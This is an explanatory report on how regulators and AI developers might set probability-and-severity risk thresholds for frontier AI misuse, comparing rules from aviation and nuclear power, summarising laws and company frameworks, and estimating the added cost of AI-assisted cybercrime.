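# Setting AI risk thresholds for harms with almost no historical base rate

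## What a risk threshold is and why a missing record makes one hard to set

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of a harm, beyond which a decision-maker must act. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and shipping have long used such limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites US aviation guidance, under which a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Governments and AI companies are now trying to write comparable limits for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The misuses that worry them most include cyberattacks and attacks with biological weapons.

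Suppose a developer has trained an AI system and must decide whether to release it. Its staff suspect that the system could help criminals break into computer networks and might also help someone build a biological weapon. Incident reports and insurance claims can give them at least a rough idea of how often cyberattacks happen and what they cost, but mass-casualty bioterrorism has almost no such record. The developer still needs a limit for both harms to make the release decision, and it can't wait for data on biological attacks to accumulate, because the limit is meant to prevent those attacks.

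### The basic terms

People in this field use the term "risk threshold" loosely. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 safety framework called its limits "risk thresholds" even though they were based on what a model can do rather than on risk. The examples below use made-up figures.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | A limit on the probability and severity of a harm, beyond which a decision-maker must act | A release may not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000 |
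| Capability threshold | A description of what an AI system can do that triggers safeguards, as a stand-in for risk | The system can guide an untrained person through work that normally takes an expert |
| Trigger | The measurable result that counts as crossing a threshold | In a trial, novices with the system score at least twice as high as novices without it |
| Base rate | How often an event of a given kind has happened, per year or per opportunity | Ransomware hit 30 of a country's 1,000 hospitals last year, or 3% |
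| Expected harm | Probability multiplied by severity, summed over possible outcomes, usually per year | A yearly chance of 1 in 100 of 500 deaths comes to 5 deaths a year |
| Added risk | The risk with an AI system available minus the risk without it | The yearly chance of an attack is 3 in 10,000 with the system and 2 in 10,000 without it, so the added risk is 1 in 10,000 |
| Uplift | The improvement in a person's performance of a task that comes from using an AI system | Novices complete 40% of a task with the system and 25% without it, an uplift of 15 percentage points |

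Uplift is how much AI help improves a person's performance at a task, and a trial can measure it. It is easily confused with added risk, which is how much the AI raises the risk of harm in the world. Added risk also depends on how many people want to do the harm and what other obstacles they face, so a large uplift may add very little risk if almost nobody is trying to do it.

Koessler and colleagues say added risk should be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also acknowledge that it is unclear whether the baseline should be the world without any current AI systems or the world with every other company's systems. If each company includes its rivals' systems in the baseline, each can call its own contribution small while the total risk rises. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)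 documents that developers use different baselines, which makes their claims about added risk hard to compare.

### Two ways to use the limit

In most industries, a company estimates the risk of an activity and compares the estimate directly with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates the risk again.

A developer or regulator can also use a risk threshold indirectly, to set a capability threshold. They first write down the risk threshold, then build a risk model, a calculation that splits a harm into steps or factors and combines their estimated values. The model gives the level of capability at which risk would exceed the threshold unless certain safeguards were in place. That level becomes the capability threshold, and from then on the company tests for the capability. Koessler and colleagues find a precedent in US nuclear regulation, where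 officials use safety goals to judge which new requirements power plants need.

Using a risk threshold indirectly, to set a capability threshold, still requires a risk estimate, but the estimate is made earlier, when no launch depends on it. Suppose the limit on added risk is 1 in 10,000 a year for a mass-casualty attack, and the risk model assumes that five groups a year seriously try. The system may then raise each group's chance of success by about 1 in 50,000, and the capability threshold belongs at the point where the system's help would have that effect. If the right number of groups is fifty, the allowable increase falls to 1 in 500,000.

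Koessler and colleagues make several arguments for risk thresholds, however a company uses them. Risk thresholds set a limit on harm itself, which is what society cares about, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless. Cyber and biological risks can be measured in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, so a company can hold both to the same standard and spend its safety budget accordingly. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable. Risk thresholds also leave companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule prescribing particular safeguards might soon be out of date.

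Using a risk threshold directly ties the decision to the risk estimate, and it can catch a danger that a badly placed or outdated capability threshold would miss. But it depends on an estimate that nobody can yet make reliably. Past incidents are few, understanding of how AI systems fail is poor, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Direct use also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about separate steps of an attack so that no single person controls the result.

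With indirect use, everyday decisions depend on tests of the model, whose results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. But a complete risk model is extremely hard to build for a general-purpose technology, and people may still be tempted, though less strongly, to shade the estimates. Koessler and colleagues nonetheless recommend indirect use as the main use, with direct comparison as a supplement. They argue that the risk threshold should not determine the decision alone in either case while estimates remain this poor. They would even let a company keep a capability threshold that is too lax by its own estimates, if the capability brings large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. For biological risk there will nearly always be such reasons, so the exception could apply to much of what the rule is meant to cover.

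Other experts share the hesitation, though they order the two uses differently. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) asked 166 experts from government, business, academia and civil society to rate their agreement with a list of statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions averaged 1.22, while the statement that they should help set capability thresholds averaged only 0.56. Informing a decision is a weak requirement, however. A strict rule against deploying any system over the limit averaged 0.00, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable.

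Companies have meanwhile adopted capability thresholds, mostly without stating a risk threshold to justify them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, defends this as a workable compromise, since capabilities are easier to measure than risk and a better proxy for it than the computing power used in training. Capability thresholds tend to leave out how likely the harm is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework 0% for a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because the framework describes severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but attaches no probability to any specific risk. Koessler and colleagues note that ignoring likelihood can also make a capability threshold too strict, because other obstacles may keep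 the harm from happening.

### How much risk there is, and how much is tolerable

A developer who calls a system's risk "acceptable" has judged both how much risk there is and how much is tolerable. The first judgment depends on facts about how many people will attempt an attack, how much the system would help them and how many victims there would be. Evidence can inform all of these estimates, even if only weakly. But evidence about attackers can't settle how much risk is tolerable, because that depends on what people value. Koessler and colleagues list some of the value judgments involved, including how much to value a human life, how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when little is known. They observe that companies already make these judgments whenever they release a system, but don't write them down.

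The two questions also need different people to answer them. A virologist or an intelligence analyst may be better than most at estimating the probability of an attack, but has no special authority over how much danger the public should bear. Koessler and colleagues would leave that decision to regulators, since the harm would fall largely on outsiders. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly opposed companies setting thresholds alone (−1.43, the lowest score in the survey). They also tended to oppose governments setting them alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that include companies, governments, academia, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

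Confusing the estimate of a risk with the limit on it can distort the result in either direction. If a company sees the estimate before choosing the limit, it will tend to set the limit just above the estimate. Caution can also be counted twice. Suppose the best guess for a risk is 1 in 100,000 and the public would tolerate 1 in 10,000. The estimator is unsure, so reports 1 in 10,000. The people setting the limit worry about the same uncertainty and lower it to 1 in 100,000. The system's reported risk is now ten times the limit, although the best guess was a tenth of what the public would accept. To avoid this, somebody has to decide whether the safety margin belongs in the estimate or the limit, and apply it only there.

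### Probabilities that come from counting and probabilities that do not

The hospital example in the table derives a probability from a frequency. Ransomware hit 30 of 1,000 hospitals, and anyone who counts the same records will get 3%. To apply that figure to a particular hospital next year, an analyst has to use judgment to choose a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question for their frequency to apply.

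A probability can instead express a degree of belief, or how strongly a person expects something given all that they know. A person whose degree of belief is 1 in 1,000 would regard odds of 999 to 1 against the event as a fair bet. Two well-informed people can disagree about such a number without either having miscounted. Degrees of belief follow the same arithmetic as frequencies and are written the same way, but they are harder to check. More observations will test a frequency, while a degree of belief about a single event can only be tested indirectly, by collecting many of the same person's judgments and seeing whether the things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. For events with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, a proper check would take longer than a human lifetime.

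Any probability assigned to large-scale AI-assisted bioterrorism has to be a degree of belief. No such attack has occurred, so the observed frequency is zero, but hardly anyone thinks the risk is zero. Koessler and colleagues write that with so few past incidents, estimates have to draw mostly on modelling and expert judgment, which they rate as less reliable. When a step in a risk model has no counts behind it, someone has to estimate it by judgment, so the model's result also rests on judgment. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts this situation with aviation, where regulators can rely on empirical data and well-understood failure modes.

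Risk estimates for cyberattacks also depend partly on judgment, because past incidents happened when AI systems were weaker, and applying their frequency to a new system requires a belief about what has changed. But that belief only adjusts an existing number, while for biological attacks it has to supply most of the number. Precursors, which are attempts, near misses or partial failures that could have led to the full harm, help a little because they are more common than the harm itself. Refusing to name a probability doesn't help, since a company that releases a system has accepted some level of risk whether or not it wrote the level down.

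Suppose a country suffers 100 cyberattacks a year that cost $1 million each, and also faces a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of a biological attack that would cost $100 billion. The expected harm from each danger is $100 million a year, so a limit on expected harm alone would treat them alike.

After ten years the cyber record holds about 1,000 attacks. If the attacks are independent of one another, chance moves a count of that size by about 3% (the square root of 1,000 is roughly 32), so the true rate very probably lies between 94 and 106 attacks a year. The biological record most likely holds nothing, and it would most likely hold nothing over a very wide range of true risks:

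| True yearly chance of the attack | Expected harm per year | Chance that ten years pass without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | 90.4% |

If someone started by giving each row an equal chance of being right, ten years without an event would change those chances only to about 35%, 34% and 31%, even though the rows differ a hundredfold in expected harm. This also weakens the argument that risk thresholds let a company hold cyber and biological risks to one standard. Both estimates use the same units, but the cyber figure is accurate to within a few per cent, while the biological one can change tenfold depending on whom the company asks.

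### Who has to set the limits

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The pledge, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them to explain how they chose the thresholds and not to develop or deploy a system if they cannot keep its risk below them. A company may define its thresholds in terms of capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the system, so it can keep the promise without stating a probability. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative said they would work on such thresholds too, and named help with chemical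 or biological weapons as one of the severe risks. By December 2025, four more companies had signed the pledge and twelve companies had published safety policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. One way to comply is to follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Providers that sign it undertake to estimate the probability and severity of each such risk, either as a number or in words such as "moderate". They also define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, apply a safety margin, and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose the acceptable level themselves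 but must set it in advance. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but it describes the probability only as "foreseeable and material". The Seoul pledge and the EU code don't give a probability figure either, so developers still have to choose one.

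## Choosing the harm and the level of risk to tolerate

A developer has to define the harm before it can choose a probability. "The risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism must stay below 1 in 10,000" could be a strict limit or a lax one, depending on whether it covers a month or a decade and whether poisoning one person counts as an attack.

### Writing down the harm

A complete description names the attacker, the event, the smallest number of victims that counts, the period, the place, the unit of harm, and the world without AI that serves as the comparison. For a deliberate epidemic it might read:

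> AI systems must not raise the yearly probability that a non-state group starts an epidemic killing at least 1,000 people, anywhere in the world, by more than 1 in 10,000 compared with a world without AI.

The 1 in 10,000 figure comes from a British transport limit discussed below. Changing another part of the sentence without also changing the figure would accidentally make the limit stricter or laxer.

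| Change to the description | Equally strict limit |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 10,000 |
| Count only epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cover ten years instead of one | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Cover only one of three equally dangerous kinds of attacker | About 1 in 30,000 |
| Compare with a world that has last year's AI systems, which already added 6 in 100,000 | 4 in 100,000 |

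The 10,000-death limit keeps expected harm at 0.1 deaths a year, assuming each epidemic kills only the minimum number of people. US regulators changed the range of events that each limit covers in their rocket-launch rules. According to Koessler and colleagues, the rules used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total allowed risk about the same.

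Koessler and colleagues suggest measuring AI risk over a twelve-month period because it fits the business cycle, but they warn that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so the attack could fall outside that period. A developer can address this by applying the limit to every year in which people can use the system. Limits per use, like aviation's limits per flight-hour, would work badly because a system that holds a billion conversations a day could cause an attack every day and still meet a limit of one attack per billion conversations.

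A risk threshold also has to define the area it covers and when a harm counts as caused by the model. US nuclear regulators look at individuals within 1 mile of a plant and at the population within 50 miles. AI companies sell their systems worldwide, so Koessler and colleagues think the area may have to be unlimited. For causation, they suggest using the legal test of whether the harm would have happened without the model. They add that a threshold could cover only direct effects, which would include attacks by a system's users but not, for example, harm to workers displaced by AI.

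Deaths are the natural unit of harm for an epidemic, and dollars are the natural unit for most cyberattacks. Regulators compare the two using the value of a statistical life, which they can derive from what people pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that illustrative value, an epidemic that kills 1,000 people is as bad as a cyberattack that costs $10 billion, before counting the epidemic's own economic damage.

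### Tolerable levels in other industries

Regulators have set risk limits in roughly three ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. Some based them on risks people already accept, such as driving. A few weighed costs against benefits, and most copied another industry or country. Copying explains why so many regulators allow the same risk to an individual, a 1 in a million chance of death per year.

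Shipping regulators attempted a cost-benefit calculation. They compared aviation's benefit, measured by company revenue, with the number of deaths it causes, and held ships to the same ratio. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefit, since a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than to the company whose system helped make it. Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts, who agreed that thresholds need a justification but did not agree on what would justify a particular one.

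*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that compiles limits from many fields, and Koessler and colleagues give these figures:

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that kills or seriously injures a few people | Between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour, depending on severity |
| US aviation | Failure that kills many people | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
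| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| French nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 10 million per year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |

The UK nuclear rule has two limits. Between them, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If society values a statistical life at $10 million, an operator in this band could hardly refuse a safeguard that costs $2 million per death prevented, but could refuse one that costs $2 billion. The US agency responsible for many large dams now applies the principle at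 every level of risk, even below its guideline.

The band suits a risk that nobody can estimate well. A developer whose estimate falls inside it doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 200,000, because it must look for affordable safeguards either way. However, the developer must still judge how much each safeguard helps, and honest estimates of a biological risk can differ by more than the factor of 100 that the UK band spans.

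Limits on the risk to an individual don't distinguish between 1,000 separate deaths and one disaster that kills 1,000 people. For disasters, regulators use societal-risk curves. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows how often per year an event kills at least that many. The regulator draws a limit line that slopes downward, since larger disasters must be rarer. The estimated curve for a plant or activity has to stay below that line at every number of deaths.

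The slope of the line determines how much rarer larger disasters must be. On the simplest line, an event with ten times the deaths is allowed to happen a tenth as often. The Dutch nuclear rule is steeper, as Koessler and colleagues report. Its maximum yearly probability is 1 in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths and falls a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in deaths, reaching 1 in a billion for an accident with 1,000 deaths.

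Regulators disagree widely about the acceptable yearly probability of an event with 1,000 deaths. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which it ranged from 1 in a million down to 1 in 100 billion. At the lenient end, the UK considers 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and 1 in a million acceptable for transporting dangerous substances. The corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion.

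Suppose a government applies the UK transport limits to AI, replacing "an accident that kills 1,000 people" with "an epidemic that kills at least 1,000 people and would not have happened without AI". All AI systems together may then add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an epidemic each year. Below 1 in a million, nobody needs to reduce the risk further. Between the two limits, developers must keep reducing it while the cost is reasonable. For an epidemic that kills at least a million people, 1,000 times as many, the simplest slope divides both limits by 1,000.

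Other rules give very different answers:

| Rule applied to AI-enabled epidemics | At least 1,000 deaths | At least 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| UK transport, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10 million per year |
| UK transport, lower limit | 1 in 1 million per year | 1 in 1 billion per year |
| Dutch nuclear rule, extended | 1 in 1 billion per year | 1 in 1,000 trillion per year |
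| 1 in 1 million per person, for 8 billion people | 8 epidemics per year | 1 in 125 per year |

The rule for individuals would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year if everyone on Earth were exposed, which is absurd. Regulators wrote it for people who live near a plant or work in a dangerous job. The threshold therefore depends mostly on which industry is copied. AI has no obvious counterpart, whereas US nuclear regulators could compare their plants with coal, the competing source of electricity.

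### The levels in law and company policy

AI laws and company policies mostly specify only the size of the harm:

| Source | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI's framework | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| UK National Risk Register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 dead | Tens of billions of pounds | Tens of millions of pounds |
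| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Roughly $100 million |

The first version of New York's RAISE Act set a higher threshold of death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its definition now matches California's. The harm must come from a single incident, and the developer's model must "materially contribute" to it. A hundred separate cyberattacks costing $20 million each, or $2 billion in total, would therefore fall outside the definition.

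The last column of the table divides the money by the number of people. The result shows how each author weighs economic damage against harm to people, though none of them presents it as a value of life. At $10 million per life, OpenAI's monetary threshold for severe harm is equivalent to tens of thousands of deaths, but its threshold for deaths is a few thousand. So OpenAI sets a much higher bar for purely economic damage, which is the usual result of a cyberattack.

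The definition comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which capabilities need safeguards. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get enough attention. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, uses a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI commits in that document to keeping risk within "acceptable levels" and to considering both the scale and the probability of harm, but its rules for accepting a risk include no number.

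The higher level may change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The existing version still applied on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

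Changing the definition of the harm also requires changing the tolerated probability. Under the simplest rule, where tolerated probability is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, 1 in 10,000 a year for 1,000 deaths corresponds to 1 in 500 a year for 50 deaths. Companies have not had to make this adjustment because they have not set a probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, found that none of 12 companies stated its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability or documented how it had arrived at its tolerance. Meta scored highest on setting a tolerance, at 22%. Its framework describes specific outcomes that the company must prevent, such as widespread economic damage from online fraud, but does not specify how unlikely they must be.

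### A multiple of the baseline or an absolute amount

A company could promise that its system will not raise the risk of an attack by more than 10%. This relative limit is easier to check than an absolute one because the company doesn't need to know how many groups are attempting attacks. If AI help raises each group's chance of success by 10%, successful attacks rise by 10% whether five groups are trying or fifty. Trials with human participants also tend to produce estimates of relative increases.

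US nuclear regulators have used a relative limit successfully. Under their safety goal, a plant should add less than 0.1% to the risk of death that people already face from accidents and cancer. Both background risks are well known and far from zero, so analysts could convert the percentage into absolute figures using US death rates from the 1980s. The industry still uses those figures.

Nobody knows the background risk of bioterrorism. If it could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 a year, a 10% limit on the increase would allow AI to add anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and a company could loosen its own limit by arguing that the world was already dangerous. The percentage is meaningless for attackers who had no chance of success before, since any help is an infinite increase. It also leaves out people who attempt an attack only because AI makes success seem possible.

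In cybersecurity, the choice between an absolute and a relative limit matters less. If attacks of some kind cost $10 billion a year, a 10% increase is $1 billion, and anyone can convert one into the other. The absolute figure is still better to publish because 10% sounds smaller than $1 billion. For biological attacks, only an absolute limit works. A ratio from a trial can help estimate the added risk, but someone still has to multiply it by a guess about the baseline.

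### One limit per model or one for all developers

If ten developers each add a separate risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total is about 1 in 1,000 a year. Nuclear regulators accept that total risk grows with the number of reactors. In a country with 100 reactors, each at the US limit for core damage, one core would be damaged every century on average. But the number of reactors grows slowly and a government licenses each one, while AI companies can release several models a year.

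A separate limit on each model is practical because a company can check its own compliance without knowing its rivals' estimates, and a newcomer doesn't reduce everybody else's allowance. But the public is exposed to the total risk, so a limit meant to reflect how much risk society will tolerate has to cover all developers. If the total limit is 1 in 10,000 and ten developers share it equally, each is allowed 1 in 100,000.

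Dividing the tolerable risk equally would allow a little-used model as much risk as one with a billion users, while dividing it in proportion to use would favour the largest companies. The total risk also depends on how the systems interact. A second system adds almost nothing if it offers an attacker the same help as the first, but the total may exceed the sum of the individual risks if an attacker can combine the systems to get past different obstacles. Working this out would require access to every company's estimates, so in practice a regulator would have to do it.

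Without a regulator, many companies judge a model by how much risk it adds to that from models already on the market. A serious argument for this is that if a rival has already released a system that gives attackers the same help, withholding another one prevents no attacks and deprives people of its benefits. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that a standard fixed at a past date could hold back careful developers while others carry on with weaker safeguards. The least careful companies might then end up with the most users.

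The same industry body acknowledges a problem it calls "risk creep". Suppose each company may add up to 2 in 100,000 to the risk from existing systems, and ten companies in turn each add 1 in 100,000. Each release stays within its allowance, but together they use up the whole limit of 1 in 10,000. One reckless release also raises the baseline for later releases. Koessler and colleagues warn that if the baseline includes systems that companies only expect their rivals to release, each company could justify a reckless release by predicting that the others will be reckless.

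Company policies reflect both concerns, as the Frontier Model Forum's summary from June 2025 shows:

- OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, say publicly that it has made the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that this could extend even to a model with "critical risk".
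- Google says its use of some protections may depend on whether other companies adopt them, since they do much less good if only one company has them.
- Anthropic measured a model's risk before safeguards against a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider the safeguards it required if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.
- Meta looks for outcomes that attackers could not achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models.

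OpenAI's condition about overall risk is sensible, but a company that applies it on its own has a conflict of interest. It would be better to keep two comparisons separate. Comparing the total risk from all AI systems with the risk in a world without them shows whether society is over its limit. A comparison with rival models shows whether holding back one model would reduce the risk. If the total is too high and holding back the model would not lower it, the risk is still intolerable, and the remedy is for governments to act against the systems that already provide the same help.

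### Expected deaths or extra weight on the largest disasters

A 1 in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths and a certainty of 100 deaths have the same expected harm. Regulators who treat them alike count every life equally. If they spend extra to prevent the large disaster, they have less to spend on preventing common accidents, and more people may die in total. The simplest societal-risk line follows this reasoning, since an accident that kills ten times as many people is allowed one-tenth as often.

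The Dutch nuclear rule gives extra weight to large accidents, and there are good reasons to do the same for epidemics. An epidemic that kills a million people may also overwhelm hospitals and shut down much of the economy, so it could do more than 1,000 times the damage of one that kills 1,000. A disaster that ends humanity also prevents all future lives. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin where harm is more severe and harder to reverse. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that many people accept a chance of human extinction far higher than the risk of death that ordinary safety rules allow for one person.

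Some of this extra weight can go into the severity estimate instead. If that estimate already includes the economic damage and the deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, also using a steeper line would count them twice.

A very steep line also sets limits that nobody can check. If the Dutch rule were extended to an epidemic with a million deaths, it would allow a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 trillion, and no test of an AI system could show that the risk is that low. The same forum post, despite its concern about extinction, warns against rules that lead companies to produce fake low probabilities supported by clever experiments. A regulator who wants extra protection could choose a smaller penalty and state it openly. Starting from 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 deaths, a proportional line allows 1 in 10 million for a million deaths, and a tenfold penalty would lower that to 1 in 100 million.

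## Setting a cyberattack threshold from incident records

After choosing a limit, a developer must estimate how much harm its system would add. For cybercrime, it can start with what attacks already cost and estimate how much AI would raise the total. Victims file about a million complaints a year with the FBI alone, so cybercrime is a good test of how precise a threshold can be when records exist.

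### What cybercrime costs

In 2024 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 859,532 complaints, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The central estimate is about thirty times the IC3 figure.

Most of the gap has simple causes. IC3's complaints come mainly from the US, and the world economy is 3.8 times the size of the US economy. IC3's head also estimated that only 10% to 12% of US victims filed a complaint in 2016. Multiplying $16.6 billion by 10 and then by 3.8 gives $631 billion, before counting what victims spend on repairs and protection. But people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain, so multiplying by 10 may greatly overstate the losses. If victims reported 90% of losses,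 the same calculation would give only $70 billion.

Lukosiute and colleagues therefore relied mainly on surveys, which ask a random sample of people or businesses whether they were victims. A UK government survey of 2,180 businesses found that 43% had suffered a breach or attack in the past year. About 16% of those had a bad outcome, such as stolen money, and their worst incident cost £8,260 on average. Averaged over all the businesses surveyed, that is about $730 each. Lukosiute and colleagues multiplied this figure by 3 to cover the year's other incidents, by 1.43 million UK businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the UK economy to the world's. The result is about $180 billion, which they rounded to $200 billion. The factor of 3 is a guess. It would be 1 if only the worst incident cost anything, and about 20 if every attack were as costly as the worst.

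The published calculation puts individuals' losses at another $200 billion or so, based on a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults. The survey covered six kinds of crime, which made up 30% of cybercrime against individuals in 2019 but only 14% in 2024, after a boom in investment scams. The calculation uses 30%; using 14% would raise the estimate to about $440 billion. That is close to a newer Global Anti-Scam Alliance figure of more than $442 billion stolen worldwide in 2024–25, cited in *Tracking the unseen* (2026), a report by the UN crime institute UNICRI. Two rough estimates can agree by luck, but the true total may well be above $500 billion.

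The last $100 billion is spending on prevention. Market research firms estimate that the world spends roughly $200 billion a year on cybersecurity. Lukosiute and colleagues assumed that half of it pays for cleaning up after attacks, a cost they had already counted.

Losses reported to IC3 rose 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025, and fraud accounted for 85% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). IC3 also counted complaints involving AI for the first time. There were 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million, or 4% of all reported losses, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. These figures don't measure the harm AI added, because victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI, and some of the scammers would have succeeded without it.

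With a million complaints, random variation would change the count by only about 0.1%. The cost estimate is still uncertain by a factor of ten, because its errors come from who reports incidents, what counts as a loss, and how one country's losses are scaled to the world. Collecting more complaints of the same kind doesn't reduce those errors.

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, AI would have to raise that total by 20% to add $100 billion, 2% to add $10 billion, or 0.2% to add $1 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues warn that nobody could detect increases of this size in the totals. They suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in whom fraud operations hire, and having a standing panel of experts interpret the signs together.

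### Attempts, success and harm

A developer can't see AI's effect in the totals, so it has to calculate that effect from a risk model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from low-skill fraud to operations by states. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, it uses 80 million attempts, a 10% success rate and $10,000 per success, which comes to $80 billion a year.

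They then estimated the effect of offering the public a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They assumed 20% more phishing attempts, of which 12% would succeed. Sixteen million extra attempts at that rate and $10,000 each add $19.2 billion. The other rows work the same way:

| Attack | Yearly harm without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate without AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
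|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $80 billion | 20% | 10% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | 15% | 10% | 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | 15% | 17% | 20% | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | $55 billion | 10% | 20% | 30% | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | $100 billion | 10% | 50% | 60% | $12 billion |
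| Data theft from large firms | $50 billion | 10% | 50% | 60% | $6 billion |
| Four kinds of attack on well-defended organisations, suppliers and infrastructure | $90 billion | 2–5% | 10–20% | 0.1–1% | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | | $67.9 billion |

The success rate drops in the last row of attacks because Anterola and colleagues expect that AI will lead less skilled people to try them and that most of those people will fail.

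The first four rows, which cover common fraud, malware and small-firm ransomware, add up to $49.65 billion, or 73% of the total. Only about a quarter of the total depends on how well the system can carry out a sophisticated attack. The calculation still gives $49.9 billion for a system that can't complete such an attack.

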